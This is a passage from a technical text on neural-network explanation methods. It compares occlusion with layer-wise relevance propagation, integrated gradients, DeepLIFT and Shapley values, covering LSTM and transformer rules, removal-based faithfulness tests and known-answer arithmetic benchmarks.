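In the five-pixel model the slope is 1 for each middle pixel, so gradient × input gives relevances of 1, 3 and 1, the same as the basic rule. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP equals gradient × input in any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs, provided every layer uses the basic rule (or the epsilon rule with a negligible ε). Gradients are unsteady in deep networks, and so are the resulting maps, which is a good reason to use other rules in at least some layers.

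Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path)

With a black image as the reference, the five pixels brighten together. The output stays at zero for the first 60% of the way and then rises, so the average slope for each middle pixel is 0.4 and the relevances are 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4. Single-pixel occlusion gives a different average slope because it changes only one pixel at a time.

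DeepLIFT, a propagation method that resembles LRP, approximates the result of integrated gradients with one backward pass instead of several gradient computations. It runs the network on both the input and the reference, then propagates the differences in activation backward. In the example, the neuron's sum rises from −3 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so each unit of contribution receives 2/5, and the map is again 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree closely, except in networks that multiply features together.

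All these methods agree when the model is linear and has no bias. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , replacing feature i with zero removes the term wᵢxᵢ, so that is its occlusion value. The slope is wᵢ, so gradient × input is also wᵢxᵢ. The basic rule gives feature i the fraction wᵢxᵢ/f(x) of the total relevance f(x), which is again wᵢxᵢ. Integrated gradients from zero and Shapley values give the same result.

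Ancona and colleagues illustrate the linear case with a forecast of capital from two investments, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, every method attributes $105,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second. They also trained a very shallow network to classify film reviews and found the methods practically equivalent, because each word contributed to the output almost independently of the others. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them would be right about a deeper network, since it may only mean that the model is close to linear on the task.

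### Redundant features and features that interact

Redundancy is the simplest way for the methods to come apart. Take two features and the function

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For the input (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If we set only one feature to zero, the output is still 1 − 0 = 1, so occlusion gives both features zero relevance. Removing both brings the output to zero. The words "dreadful" and "awful" in the earlier film review are redundant in this way.

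LRP doesn't automatically do better. We can write the function as a network with two hidden neurons. Their activations are 2 and 1, and their contributions to the output, which are also their relevances, are 2 and −1. The first neuron passes a relevance of 1 to each feature. The second receives 1 from each feature and −1 from its bias, so under the basic rule it passes −1 to each feature and 1 to the bias. Each feature gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as under occlusion, and LRP assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias.

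If we apply the positive-only rule in the first layer, it splits the second neuron's relevance of −1 equally between the two features and assigns none to the bias. Each feature then receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This seems fair for two interchangeable features, and integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result. The change from 0 to 0.5 comes entirely from how the rule treats one bias, so a claim that LRP detects redundancy is incomplete unless the rule is specified.

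Interaction has the opposite effect on occlusion. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ and the input (2, 3), the output is 6. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so occlusion gives each a relevance of 6. The relevances sum to 12, twice the output. The Shapley values are 3 and 3, because restoring a factor adds 6 if the other is already present and nothing otherwise.

The table collects the results for the three small models. All replacement and reference values are zero.

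| Method | Five-pixel model, middle pixels | Redundant features | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature occlusion | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Gradient × input | 1, 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1, 3, 1 (bias −3) | 0, 0 (bias 1) | needs a separate rule |
| LRP, positive-only rule in the first layer | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | needs a separate rule |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 |
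| Shapley values | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 |
| Output to be explained | 2 | 1 | 6 |

On redundant features, the table shows that the basic propagation rule agrees with occlusion and the positive-only rule agrees with Shapley values, so the results do not separate occlusion from propagation methods as a group.

### A rule for gates

The rules so far divide relevance among the terms of a sum, but products need a separate rule. Products are common in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text word by word and were the standard design for language before transformers. An LSTM stores information in memory cells. A signal carries new content, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of it enters the cell. The signal is multiplied by the gate, giving tanh(z_s) · sigmoid(z_g), where z_s and z_g are weighted sums of the inputs to the signal and the gate, and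 tanh is an activation function with outputs between −1 and 1.

Arras and colleagues give all the relevance of the product to the signal and none to the gate, first because gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Their second reason is mathematical: they find the nearest point at which the product would be zero and credit each factor according to its distance from that point. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so only the signal can bring the product to zero. The gate does not need to change, so it receives no relevance. The argument is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU, but only approximate for a standard LSTM, which uses tanh. If the signal also passes through a sigmoid, the same reasoning leads to a different rule.

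They compared this rule with three others: equal halves, shares in proportion to z_g and z_s, and shares in proportion to their absolute values. For each rule, they deleted the most relevant words from film-review sentences and recorded how often the network still found the right class. Giving all the relevance to the signal did about as well as occlusion. The other three rules were hardly better than deleting words at random, although the network and the LRP rules used elsewhere in it stayed the same.

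The rule can miss effects that occlusion detects. If "not" affected a prediction only by closing a gate on "good", the rule would assign "not" no relevance, even though deleting it could reverse the prediction. In a real LSTM, each word feeds into both signals and gates, so the rule usually misses only part of a word's effect.

The memory cell also affects how LRP spreads relevance over a sentence. At each step, a forget gate scales the cell's old content, and LRP scales the relevance of earlier words by the same factors. If the forget gate is always 0.9, a word read 20 steps before the end gets about 12% of the relevance that an equally strong word would get at the last step. This accurately reflects the cell, which retains only about 12% of the content from that earlier step.

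### Transformers

A transformer processes its input as tokens, and attention determines how much each token draws on the others. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a matching score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. A propagation method therefore has to pass relevance through two products and a softmax, as well as through normalisation layers, which rescale each token's numbers by their spread.

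*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants and passes relevance only through the values. It therefore handles attention weights like the gates of an LSTM and has a similar weakness. If a token matters only because it directs attention elsewhere, it gets no relevance for that effect.

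Achtibat and colleagues wanted to include that effect. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of every product equally between its two factors, which is what Shapley values with a zero reference would give. The half that goes to the attention weights continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the matching scores, s₁, s₂ and so on the resulting weights, and Rₖ the relevance of weight k, the relevance of score i is

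xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σₖ Rₖ)

For two tokens with scores of 1 and 0, the softmax weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 0.27 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.73 is lost to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax produces equal, positive weights even when its scores are all zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores. For normalisation, they keep the 2022 solution and pass relevance through unchanged, because a linear approximation at the actual input would assign almost everything to a bias.

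How much the treatment of attention matters depends on the network. On a removal test with a vision transformer, where random maps scored 0.01, Achtibat and colleagues measured 2.53 for CP-LRP with the epsilon rule and 6.06 after they changed only the linear layers to the gamma rule. Full AttnLRP, also with the gamma rule, scored 6.19, so the choice of rule for the linear layers mattered far more in that network than the treatment of attention. On Mixtral 8x7b, a language model from 2023, the treatment of attention mattered more. The word that AttnLRP rated most relevant lay inside the correct answer to a question in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

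*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in the equal division of products. Consider x₁ · x₂ · x₃ for the input (2, 3, 4), with an output of 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, equal division gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and occlusion gives every factor 24. The Shapley values are 8 each, so equal division matches them for a single product of two factors but not for a chain of products.

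They then built two small attention networks without a softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. On images of handwritten digits, the AttnLRP maps for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

The same study compared both versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores, which are single-word occlusion. On short film-review sentences and the 2018 language model BERT, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. You and colleagues treat the leave-one-out scores as correct and conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But the redundant features above show that such scores can be zero for features that matter. Both versions of LRP also did much better than leave-one-out in the study's own removal test on the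 longer reviews. The correlations are better read as a measure of agreement between LRP and occlusion, which is fairly weak on this evidence.

Later work has mostly filled gaps in these rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the ordinary neurons between them. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that all earlier versions also ignored the positional encoding, the numbers that represent each token's position. Some models add these numbers to the token's own, so ignoring them loses any relevance that belongs to them, and conservation fails. Their method, PA-LRP, divides the relevance between the two sets of numbers in proportion to their size. For models that apply positions inside the attention layers, it collects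 positional relevance from the queries and keys of every layer.

In removal tests on the language model LLaMA 3-8B, PA-LRP improved on AttnLRP by about 0.5% to 8%, depending on the task and the measure. Relevance from position alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that the earlier methods had ignored a substantial part of the explanation. On vision transformers, PA-LRP was better when the least relevant patches were removed first, but AttnLRP was better in half of the comparisons when the most relevant patches were removed first. PA-LRP's individual rules conserve relevance, but its final step discards negative relevances, so the finished map no longer adds up to the output.

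Both treatments of attention are still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers, among the methods that hold the attention weights fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to compute each token's relevance in models that process both images and text. Newer model designs need new rules. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used conservation as a guide when they extended LRP to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer for long sequences.

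### What propagation requires

LRP's backward pass takes about the same time however many pixels or words there are, whereas occlusion needs another run of the model for each one. But LRP needs the model's weights and every intermediate activation, while occlusion works on any model that returns a score, including a commercial one behind an online service. Samek and colleagues add that, for LRP, the model must consist of standard layers or be convertible into them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which runs on the record of elementary operations that machine-learning software already keeps for computing gradients. It therefore doesn't need a new implementation for each model design, though it still needs access to the inside of the model.

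The dependence on rules is harder to remove. Two networks that compute the same function can have different LRP maps, and so can one network under two sets of rules. Researchers can avoid some of these differences by first converting networks to a common form, for example by merging certain normalisation layers in convolutional networks into the convolutions before them. You et al. note that this does not solve the problem for attention.

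Rule choice also complicates comparisons. Arras and colleagues object that when Ancona and colleagues tested LRP on an LSTM, they used ordinary gradients for the products, which breaks conservation, so the poor result is weak evidence about LRP with a proper gate rule. LRP may score low in a comparison because of one unsuitable rule, or high because someone tuned the rules to the network. Achtibat and colleagues say that γ still has to be adjusted for vision transformers. Occlusion also has settings, patch size and replacement value, but they take one line to state, and anyone can repeat the measurement without knowing how the network is built.

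Some researchers use propagation to estimate quickly what an intervention would do. *RelP* (2025) applies LRP rules to the search for circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. The direct method is to replace activations inside the model one at a time and observe the output, which is occlusion applied to hidden neurons. An older shortcut estimates these effects from gradients, but gradients are noisy in large models, so RelP uses LRP instead.

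As explanations of the input, however, occlusion values measure the effect of changing it, while propagation values divide up the score that the unchanged input received. In the five-pixel model, occlusion gives the brightest pixel a relevance of 2 because the output falls by 2 when that pixel turns black. LRP gives it 3 or 1.2, depending on the rule. Both LRP values are shares of the output, and no single change to the image would confirm them. The occlusion values cannot be read as shares, since they add up to 4 when the output is only 2.

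## Why occlusion scores well on removal tests

Occlusion and removal tests both remove features and record the output, so occlusion should do well on these tests. Its advantage is certain when a test removes one feature at a time, but shrinks or disappears when a test removes many at once.

### How the tests work

The oldest of these tests is pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced together with LRP. They used binary images, where switching a pixel to the other value removes it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the test to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* and called it region perturbation. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, filled the highest-ranked square with random values, and ran the network. They then did the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones filled, and stopped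 after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated each run ten times.

Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input after the k highest-ranked features have gone, so that x⁽⁰⁾ is the original. The score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

The sum runs from k = 0 to the last step, L, and the final score is the average over all images. A high AOPC means the output fell early and far, as it should if the ranking is good.

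Samek and colleagues used the test to compare LRP with gradient maps and with deconvolution, the projection technique from Zeiler and Fergus's paper, but did not include occlusion. LRP scored highest on all three collections of photographs. They stressed that LRP has no built-in advantage on this test, because its guiding principle, conservation, has nothing to do with replacing parts of an image. That argument does not apply to occlusion, which works by replacing parts of an image.

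Most later tests are variations on this one. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues uses the area under the curve instead of the area over it, so a low score is better. For text, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) uses versions that delete or restore one word at a time through the whole ranking. Its formula for comprehensiveness is the AOPC formula with L equal to the number of words.

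Insertion and sufficiency tests work in the opposite direction, starting from an empty input and restoring features, highest-ranked first. If the explanation is good, the output should recover quickly.

| Test | Score, averaged over all steps k | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation, comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without its top k features) | higher |
| Deletion | f(x without its top k features) | lower |
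| Insertion | f(only the top k features of x) | higher |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(only the top k features of x) | lower |

Deletion and comprehensiveness always agree on which of two explanations is better if they use the same steps and the same output, since one score is f(x) minus the other. The same is true of insertion and sufficiency. Deletion and insertion can disagree because deletion removes the top features while the rest of the input is present, whereas insertion adds them while the rest is missing.

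Zhou and Shah also describe some simpler tests. The decision-flip test deletes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the predicted class changes. A longer version measures what fraction of the words must be deleted before the class changes. Deletion rank correlation deletes each word, putting it back before deleting the next, and checks whether the words with the highest relevance cause the largest falls.

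Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that uses the size of the relevances as well as their order. An explanation satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ Rᵢ (over the features in S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

The relevances of any n features must add up to the fall in the output when all n are removed together. If n is the total number of features, the relevances must add up to the difference between the output being explained and the output for an empty input.

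### Tests that repeat the occlusion measurement

Zhou and Shah prove in a few lines that no explanation can beat occlusion on deletion rank correlation or on the decision-flip test. Deletion rank correlation compares an explanation's word scores with how far the output falls when each word is deleted on its own. Occlusion uses those same drops as its scores, so its correlation is always 1.

For the decision-flip test, suppose there are two classes and the output is the probability of the predicted one. The prediction changes when this probability drops below 50%. Deleting the word that occlusion ranks highest lowers the probability most, so if deleting any single word can change the prediction, deleting that one will.

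With three or more classes, this second argument can fail. Suppose a model gives three classes 40%, 35% and 25%. Deleting one word changes the probabilities to 34%, 33% and 33%, and deleting another changes them to 38%, 45% and 17%. Occlusion ranks the first word higher because deleting it lowers the leading class by six points instead of two, but only deleting the second word changes the prediction. Zhou and Shah's experiment had two classes, so the argument holds there.

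They tested the theorem on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. Occlusion's rank correlation was 1.000, as the theorem guarantees, and LIME came next with 0.527. Deleting occlusion's top word changed 26.4% of the predictions. Since no explanation can do better, the other 73.6% would have stayed the same whichever single word was deleted. Occlusion was certain to score highest on this test, but deleting LIME's top word changed 25.5% of the predictions, only 0.9 percentage points fewer.

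*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) also connects removal tests to occlusion. When the AOPC test deletes only one word, it becomes single-word occlusion, so it measures how similar an explanation is to an occlusion map.

Other explanations are also guaranteed the best score on certain tests. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) studies a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the relevances and the actual change. Which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on how the test changes the input. Single-feature occlusion is best if the test sets one feature at a time to zero, the gradient is best if it changes one feature by a tiny amount, and Shapley values are best for another kind of change.

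Occlusion's guarantee also requires the test to remove features the same way the explanation does. For the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 1.5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1.5, so x₁ ranks higher. If the replacement value is 1 instead, the drops are 0 and 0.5, so x₂ ranks higher. An occlusion map made with one of these values would therefore rank the features in the wrong order for a test that used the other.

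Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found this effect in practice in *Double Trouble*. They re-examined input marginalisation, a version of prediction difference analysis for text. The method replaces a word with alternatives suggested by the language model BERT and averages the results. Its inventors had reported that it beat occlusion, but their test also used BERT to replace the removed words. Pham and colleagues ran both that test and the ordinary one, which deletes words, until 20% of each text was gone. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

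| Task | How the test removes words | Occlusion by deletion | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Film reviews | replaces them using BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| Relation between two sentences | deletes them | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| Relation between two sentences | replaces them using BERT | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method scored higher than the other when the test removed words in that method's own way. The same happened on the film reviews with replacements from RoBERTa. This comparison is especially informative about occlusion because input marginalisation also measures one word at a time. The two methods differ mainly in what they put in place of the removed word, and that difference was enough to reverse the result.

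Pham and colleagues add that insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle. That doesn't establish how much the bias helps occlusion on those tests, because the tests go on to remove or restore many words together.

### What happens when several features go

In an additive model, each feature contributes a fixed amount to the output, whatever the values of the others, so occlusion can find the best removal order by measuring features one at a time, however many the test removes. Suppose a ranking places a feature that contributes 1 just before a feature that contributes 3. Swapping them lowers the output between the two removals by 2 and leaves the output at every other step unchanged. A swap like this can improve any ranking that is not in descending order of contribution, so descending order is the best, and occlusion produces that order.

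In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models when removed features are set to zero in both the explanation and the test. The result holds for both insertion and deletion. Occlusion has no advantage over gradient × input or integrated gradients here, because all three give the same scores on linear models, and RISE ranks the features in the same order.

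The guarantee ends when features can stand in for each other. Consider

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃

For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 2.5. Setting x₁ or x₂ alone to zero changes nothing, because the other still supplies the maximum. Setting x₃ to zero lowers the output by 0.5. The occlusion map is (0, 0, 0.5), so a deletion test would remove x₃ first. The table shows the output after each removal for three rankings.

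| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (occlusion) | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.625 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.375 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 |

Occlusion's order gives the lowest output after one removal, but the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives the lowest average output. Removing x₁ has no effect until x₂ is removed too. The Shapley values lead to this better order. They are (1, 1, 0.5), because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable and each gets half of the 2 units they supply together. Swapping x₁ and x₂ in any of these rankings makes no difference.

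Occlusion does worse still on insertion, where a higher average is better. If we restore x₃ first, then x₁, then x₂, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which average 1.375. No order has a lower average. The best order is x₁, x₃, x₂, which averages 1.75 but is the worst order for deletion. So no single ranking is best on both tests, even for this three-feature model.

Zhou and Shah give a sentence with the same structure: "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." As with "dreadful" and "awful" in the earlier review, any one of the adjectives may be enough for a positive prediction. The results for the longer tests suggest that such cases matter in practice.

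| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words deleted before the prediction changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% |
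| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

Occlusion is guaranteed to score best when a test removes only one word. On comprehensiveness, it scored below LIME, SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and integrated gradients, but far above a random order. LIME and SHAP also delete words, but in many combinations, which probably explains why they did better on a test that removes many words. Integrated gradients deletes no words and still scored slightly higher than occlusion. Using the same operation as the test is therefore less of an advantage than Pham and colleagues' warning might suggest. LRP was not in this comparison.

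The direct search in the top row uses beam search to find the ranking with the best combined score on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It builds rankings one word at a time, trying every remaining word in the next place and keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. In the three-feature example, the search would put x₁ first, because x₁ alone restores 2 of the 2.5 units even though deleting it has no effect.

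The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 even when it kept only one partial ranking at each step. This version is close to rerunning occlusion after every deletion, except that it also measures the effect of restoring words. Most of occlusion's shortfall therefore seems to come from measuring each word only once, with the whole sentence in place. The single-ranking search took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

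One of the removal tests that Zhou and Shah tried, insertion rank correlation, was uninformative. It checks whether the output rises steadily as words are added back, starting with the least important. Random rankings scored 0.599, higher than every real explanation, including occlusion (0.396) and LIME (0.342). Zhou and Shah attribute this to a fundamental flaw in the test, so occlusion's low score is not evidence against the method.

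#### From one removed pixel to many

Sensitivity-n measures how occlusion's accuracy changes with the number of features removed. Single-feature occlusion always satisfies it for n = 1, because it defines each feature's relevance as the drop in output when that feature is removed. It can fail badly for n = 2. In the three-feature model, the relevances of x₁ and x₂ add up to 0, but removing both lowers the output by 2. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are both 1, which matches the drop for the pair but not for either feature alone, since removing just one changes nothing.

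No choice of relevances for x₁ and x₂ could be right in both cases, because one number per feature cannot represent how features combine. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP with the epsilon rule, and DeepLIFT can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method met the condition. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between each set's total relevance and the fall in the output when that set was removed. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset and increased n from one to about 80% of all features. The models included small networks for handwritten digits, Inception V3 for photographs, and two networks for film reviews.

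Occlusion's correlation was highest at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew in all the experiments, though in simple networks it remained fairly high for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for effects that depend on many features together. However, they scattered their sets at random over the input and occluded single pixels, not patches. An occlusion map made with 32-pixel patches already measures some joint effects of neighbouring pixels, so these results may understate how well it would do.

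Ancona and colleagues also ran an ordinary removal test on a picture of a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals the ranking from integrated gradients had lowered it more. Integrated gradients had given high relevance to the empty space in the middle of the digit. They suggest that several pixels there mattered together, although no single one mattered much. Occlusion would therefore have looked better if the test had stopped after ten pixels, while integrated gradients might have looked better after a hundred.

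Researchers stop removing input at very different points. Samek and colleagues replaced about 16% of each picture, Pham and colleagues deleted 20% of the words, and Zhou and Shah deleted all of them. Even when a deletion test runs to the end, its early steps count most, because the model's output is still high and most of the area under the curve falls there. Picard and colleagues found that deletion on ResNet-50 accumulated 80% of its score in a small share of the steps, while the images were still fairly close to ordinary photographs. Occlusion's measurements should be most accurate in these early steps, because they are also made with almost everything present.

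The early steps of insertion, by contrast, show the model a nearly empty image. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for four networks on 2,000 photographs. Occlusion scored between 0.115 and 0.154, below a random ranking on three of the four networks, while RISE scored between 0.439 and 0.546. RISE measures each pixel while much of the rest of the image is hidden, which is closer to the conditions of the insertion test.

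The shape of the map may also contribute. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score higher on deletion and spread-out maps score higher on insertion, where they restore more of the secondary evidence. Both papers prefer deletion because it tests the model near the actual input rather than near an arbitrary blank one. This is reasonable, though *Making Sense of Dependence* also reports that its own method scored best on deletion while RISE scored best on insertion.

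#### A recent comparison on language models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran a removal test on the text-generating models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their version of comprehensiveness blanks out words at random, with a higher chance for words of higher relevance, rather than deleting them strictly in order. It then measures how far the model's next-word predictions change. They repeated the test with the expected share of removed words ranging from 5% to 95%.

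The expected share of text removed was fixed because, in an earlier version of the test, it depended on the size of the relevances. Value Zeroing is a close relative of occlusion that blanks out one token's representation at a time inside the network. On film reviews, its relevances led to the removal of 8 words on average, while random relevances led to the removal of 80. An explanation could therefore score higher just because its relevances were larger and caused more of the text to be removed.

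With this corrected, Value Zeroing had no clear advantage. Its average score over five datasets was 0.766 on one model and 0.516 on the other, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random relevances. DeepLIFT, a propagation method, scored 0.887 and 0.517. The poor result on the first model came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, and on the other four, Value Zeroing's average was slightly above DeepLIFT's. Value Zeroing also matches the test less closely than plain occlusion does, because it acts inside the network while the test blanks out the input.

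### Occlusion and LRP on the same sentences

Neither Zhou and Shah nor Huang and Chan included LRP. Arras, Osman and colleagues compared LRP directly with occlusion in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019). Their model was an LSTM that sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46% accuracy. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted one, two or three words from each.

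The researchers deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true class from sentences that the model had classified correctly. If these words supported the correct answer, accuracy should fall. They also deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true class from sentences that the model had misclassified. These words should be evidence against the true class, so deleting them should raise accuracy.

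They computed occlusion in two ways, from the change in the probability of the true class and from the change in its logit. They summarised the results on a scale that sets the effect of random deletion to 0 and that of probability-based occlusion to 100. They chose probability-based occlusion as the upper mark because it is computed in much the same way as the test itself. It therefore scores 100 by definition, and only the other methods' scores are informative.

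| Explanation | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 (by definition) | 100 (by definition) |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional shares | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, shares by absolute value | −1 | −1 |
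| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |

Contextual decomposition is a method for LSTMs that separates a chosen word's contribution from that of the rest of the sentence. The squared gradient did worse than chance on words that count against the class because it is never negative, so its lowest values go to words that hardly matter, such as "the".

For supporting words, the best version of LRP nearly matched occlusion, scoring 97 to occlusion's 100. Arras and colleagues point out that LRP and contextual decomposition did this although they were "not tuned towards the perturbation criterion, as opposed to *Occlusion*". LRP's result is in one respect more impressive than occlusion's, because LRP found nearly the same words without deleting any.

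Their remark needs one qualification, because only one of the four versions of LRP in the table, which use the gate rules from the previous section, did well. Anyone who chose that version's rule because of this experiment would also be tuning LRP to the test.

For opposing words, LRP scored 49 and logit-based occlusion scored only 50, so the gap is mainly between logits and probabilities, not between propagation and occlusion. Accuracy depends on whether the true class scores higher than the other four. Deleting evidence for a rival class can raise the true class's probability without changing its logit, as in the three-class example at the start, so explanations of the logit miss such words. Arras and colleagues started LRP from the logit. Starting it from the log-odds, as in the earlier example of the passenger car and the locomotive, might have closed part of the gap.

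In their LSTM chapter, Arras and colleagues compared gate rules on the same sentences, deleting up to five words from each. Probability-based occlusion again performed best for opposing words.

Both experiments stayed within the range where occlusion is strongest, so LRP matched it under conditions that suit occlusion. Zhou and Shah deleted every word of similar film-review sentences and found a much weaker result for occlusion, though with a different model. It is unknown how LRP and occlusion would have compared if the first two experiments had also deleted every word. Arras and colleagues also compared the two methods on simple arithmetic, where the correct relevances are known in advance. Occlusion matched LRP on addition but not on subtraction.

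## Tests where the right answer is known

A removal test ranks explanations by how the model reacts to altered inputs. A known-answer test sets the standard in advance, by using a task in which only certain features can matter. Zhou and Shah point out a practical advantage of known-answer tests: an explanation method can't directly optimise its score, because scoring requires the answer, which the method never receives. A removal score requires only the model, so anyone can search for the explanation that scores best, as Zhou and Shah did with beam search.

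In these tests, we know which features determine the correct output because someone designed the task that way. The weakness is that we have to infer from the network's accuracy that it uses those features as intended. If it reaches the correct output in some other way, an explanation that accurately describes how it does so will score lower.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

For their arithmetic tasks, Arras and colleagues adapted the adding problem, a standard exercise for testing the memory of networks that read a sequence step by step. Each step is a pair of numbers. At two random positions, the first entry of the pair holds a number that counts and the second entry is zero. Everywhere else, the first entry is zero and the second holds a filler number that the correct answer ignores. A short sequence might be

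(0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.8)

The correct output is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 if the task is to add and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it is to subtract. The original problem used separate markers to indicate the two numbers. Arras and colleagues left these out because nobody can say how much relevance a marker should receive.

For each task they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, on sequences of up to ten steps. All the networks learned the task almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The explanations were then computed for 2,500 longer sequences. Occlusion replaced one pair at a time with (0, 0).

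If an explanation is right, the first number's relevance should have a correlation of 100% with the number itself. For the second number, the correlation should be 100% in the adding task and −100% in the subtracting task. All of the relevance should fall on the two numbers. The table shows averages over the 50 networks.

| Explanation | Adding: correlation for first, second number | Adding: share of relevance on the two numbers | Subtracting: correlation for first, second number | Subtracting: share of relevance on the two numbers |
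|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100%, 100% | 100% | 100%, −100% | 100% |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 100%, 100% | 100% | 98%, −99% | 99% |
| Gradient × input | 100%, 100% | 100% | 98%, −99% | 98% |
| Occlusion | 100%, 100% | 100% | 99%, −69% | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 100%, 100% | 100% | −26%, −50% | 49% |
| LRP, equal halves | 29%, 51% | 54% | 8%, −29% | 42% |
| LRP, shares by absolute value | 7%, 12% | 18% | 1%, −23% | 15% |
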